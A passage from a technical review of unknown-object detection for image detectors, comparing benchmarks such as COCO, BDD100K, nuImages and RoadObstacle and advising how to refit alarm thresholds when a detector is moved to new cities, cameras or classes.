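In the general version, the detector is trained on COCO, and the known test objects come from Objects365, another large photo collection. The classes match, but the pictures come from a different source, as they would if the detector were used in a new place. Oksuz and colleagues made sure every image in the known sets contains at least one known object. The images without known objects come from iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals), Objects365 and the house-number collection SVHN.

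The main result for thresholds concerns calibration, measured by LaECE, the gap between a detector's confidences and the quality of its boxes in both position and class. Oksuz and colleagues report a LaECE of roughly 10 to 20% on the test images and describe performance on the validation set as significantly better. Confidences that fit the validation images were therefore less reliable on images from another source. This is good reason to distrust an old alarm threshold too, although calibration error is not a false-alarm rate, and a feature distance might shift more or less than confidence does.

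They also found that stronger detectors get a higher DAQ, the task's overall score. A better detector may therefore help more in changed conditions than a better add-on, but we can't tell from an overall score which ability improved.

The design suits the threshold question better than the 2022 benchmark does. An engineer could set the threshold for energy or PLUM on held-out COCO images and keep it fixed while measuring false alarms on Obj45K and Obj45K-C. The driving version's unknown images are less useful, because pictures of plants and house numbers don't resemble a strange object on a road.

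*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) cites the 2023 study and, as its title indicates, deals with image degradation, which is relevant to rain, blur and poor cameras. A detector that recognises a degraded image could warn that its threshold no longer applies, but it would still need a separate score to detect an unknown object, such as a moose, in good weather.

### Unknown objects in street pictures

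Taking unknown objects from another driving dataset can make them more realistic. Kumar and colleagues report results for detectors trained on BDD100K video and tested on unknown objects from nuImages, a collection of street photographs. After preprocessing, the two datasets share no object categories. The unknowns can still be subtle. For example, nuImages has a class for trailers, which are not among BDD100K's ten classes.

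The scoring is the same as in the 2022 benchmark.

| Method | Outliers in training | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | none | 69.4 | 81.6 |
| CSI | none | 74.9 | 80.0 |
| STUD | taken from later video frames | 76.6 | 79.8 |
| Flow Feature Synthesis | generated features | 77.5 | 76.7 |

With COCO unknowns, the energy score on the ordinary BDD100K detector had an AUROC of 77.5% and an FPR95 of 60.0%. On nuImages, the best method in the table only matched that AUROC, and every method classified more than three quarters of the unknown detections as known.

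Unknown objects in street scenes may well be harder to detect, but the detectors were also trained differently. The energy score did no better on a detector trained on YouTube-VIS, a collection of general videos, where its AUROC on COCO unknowns was 67.8%. Some of the drop may therefore come from training on video. Running the nuImages test on the public BDD100K detector would separate the two effects.

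The risk of counting known objects as unknown is especially high in this test, because few street photographs contain no car, pedestrian or traffic sign. By the previous section's formula, however, known objects would have to make up about 62% of the supposed unknowns to raise FPR95 from 60.0% to 81.6% on their own. That seems too many for a screened set, though inspecting the detections would show the actual share.

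OoDIS, a benchmark by Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, allows known and unknown objects in the same picture. It includes RoadObstacle, RoadAnomaly and Fishyscapes, and labels each anomalous object separately. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Fishyscapes resembles RoadObstacle, with small objects scattered on the street in a forward-looking view.

OoDIS measures AP for unknown objects, so missing an unknown object and marking a known car "unknown" both count against a system. To test a frozen detector this way, an engineer would rank its boxes by OOD score instead of the detector's confidence. Ilyas and colleagues consider AUROC and FPR95 inapplicable here because both need separate sets of known and unknown images.

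AP can be very low even when a detector finds many objects. Ilyas and colleagues counted every box from a nuImages detector as "unknown". The detector found 61% of the objects in RoadAnomaly, but its AP was only 2.4% because most of its 7,217 boxes were false alarms. A perfect scoring method would keep the 445 correct boxes and reject the rest, so a frozen detector has a lot to gain from better scoring. Ilyas and colleagues did not test energy, nearest neighbours or PLUM, so how much these methods would help is unknown.

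### Do everyday results predict road results?

VOS, one of the few methods tested on both general photographs and driving scenes, reaches an AUROC of nearly 90% on VOC with COCO unknowns but finds only 2.9% of the objects in RoadObstacle. The detectors and measures differ, so the two numbers don't measure the same ability, but they show that a good AUROC on everyday photographs is no evidence that a system will find small objects on a road.

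Rankings can also reverse when the measure includes finding the object. Isaac-Medina, Gaus and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Open-World Object-based Anomaly Detection via Self-Supervised Outlier Synthesis*, combined virtual outliers with a detector that looks for objects of any kind. Its region proposal network learns how well centred a box is on an object, rather than how to separate objects from background, so training is less likely to teach it to ignore unknown objects such as a moose. With COCO unknowns, its average recall on VOC was 17.8%, compared with 20.6% for VOS. On BDD100K, Isaac-Medina and colleagues report a 5.4% improvement over earlier methods.

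Better boxes probably help more on driving scenes because the driving detector misses most unknown objects, while the VOC detector already draws boxes around many unknown animals and household objects that resemble its classes. This method trains on synthetic outliers, but an engineer could combine the same kind of detector with a nearest-neighbour distance, which needs neither outliers nor class names.

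Even among driving scenes, a detector's results on one test set are a poor guide to its results on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained three detectors with SynOE-OD on the same edited nuImages pictures, and each came first on a different test set. The detector with the large Swin-L backbone had the highest AP on RoadObstacle and the lowest on both RoadAnomaly and LostAndFound. They suggest that a larger backbone fits its training pictures more closely, which helps only when the test pictures are similar.

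Training on pictures similar to those the detector will see in use can help. LostAndFound and Cityscapes come from the same country and camera setup. Adding edited Cityscapes pictures to the training data raised AP on LostAndFound by 4.3 points for Grounding DINO and 3.3 for the Swin-L detector, but lowered it by 1.3 for the ResNet-50 detector. The added pictures contained synthetic outliers as well as known objects, so known objects alone might have helped less. AP on RoadObstacle and RoadAnomaly barely changed.

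### What to refit and what to keep

These results suggest that the procedure for moving a detector and its unknown-object alarm to a new kind of image should depend on whether the list of classes changes or only the surroundings do.

| Component | New city, camera or weather | New list of classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector weights | keep | train on the new classes |
| Confidence threshold | keep | reset on labelled known objects |
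| Type of score, layer, number of neighbours | keep | keep |
| Class means, covariance, stored feature vectors | keep at first | refit on the new training images |
| Alarm threshold, or PLUM's size lines and reference boxes | test, then refit | refit |

When only the surroundings change, the engineer should start with the old threshold and measure the fraction of known objects it flags as unknown in the new setting. With 1,000 independent detections and a true rate of 5%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Detections from the same drive are not independent because they share weather and lighting, so the images should come from many drives.

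If the rate is too high or too low, the engineer can set a new threshold on the same kind of detections and check it on drives not used to set it. A person should first look at the least familiar detections and remove any unknown objects. If these are left in, make up 1% of the detections and all score above the new threshold, only about 4% of known objects will raise an alarm instead of the intended 5%, and the system will miss more unknowns. If the score no longer separates known from unknown objects, a new threshold won't help, and the next step is to refit the class means, covariance or stored vectors on known objects from the new place.

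Conditions that the system can recognise, such as day and night, could have separate thresholds, as box sizes do. Each combination of condition and stratum would then need its own reference boxes, preferably hundreds.

The score and layer should stay the same for both kinds of picture, because changing them to suit the test unknowns would make the results too optimistic. If there are no results for the new kind of picture, PLUM or nearest neighbours are the safer choices, since both held up on VOC and BDD100K.

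Averages across settings would hide most of the problems in this section. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, averages 73% over VOC and BDD100K with COCO unknowns, which describes neither detector. The engineer should therefore report these results separately:

- false alarms on known objects with the old threshold and with the refitted one, for each condition and stratum
- AUROC and FPR95 for each combination of known data and source of unknowns
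- the share of labelled unknown objects on roads that get a box, and the share that the system also flags
- mAP on the known classes in the old and new surroundings

If the engineer can collect a few dozen pictures of real hazards from the new roads, they are most useful in the final test. With so few pictures, a single missed object changes recall by a few percentage points, so the test can reveal a serious failure but can't rank two similar scores.
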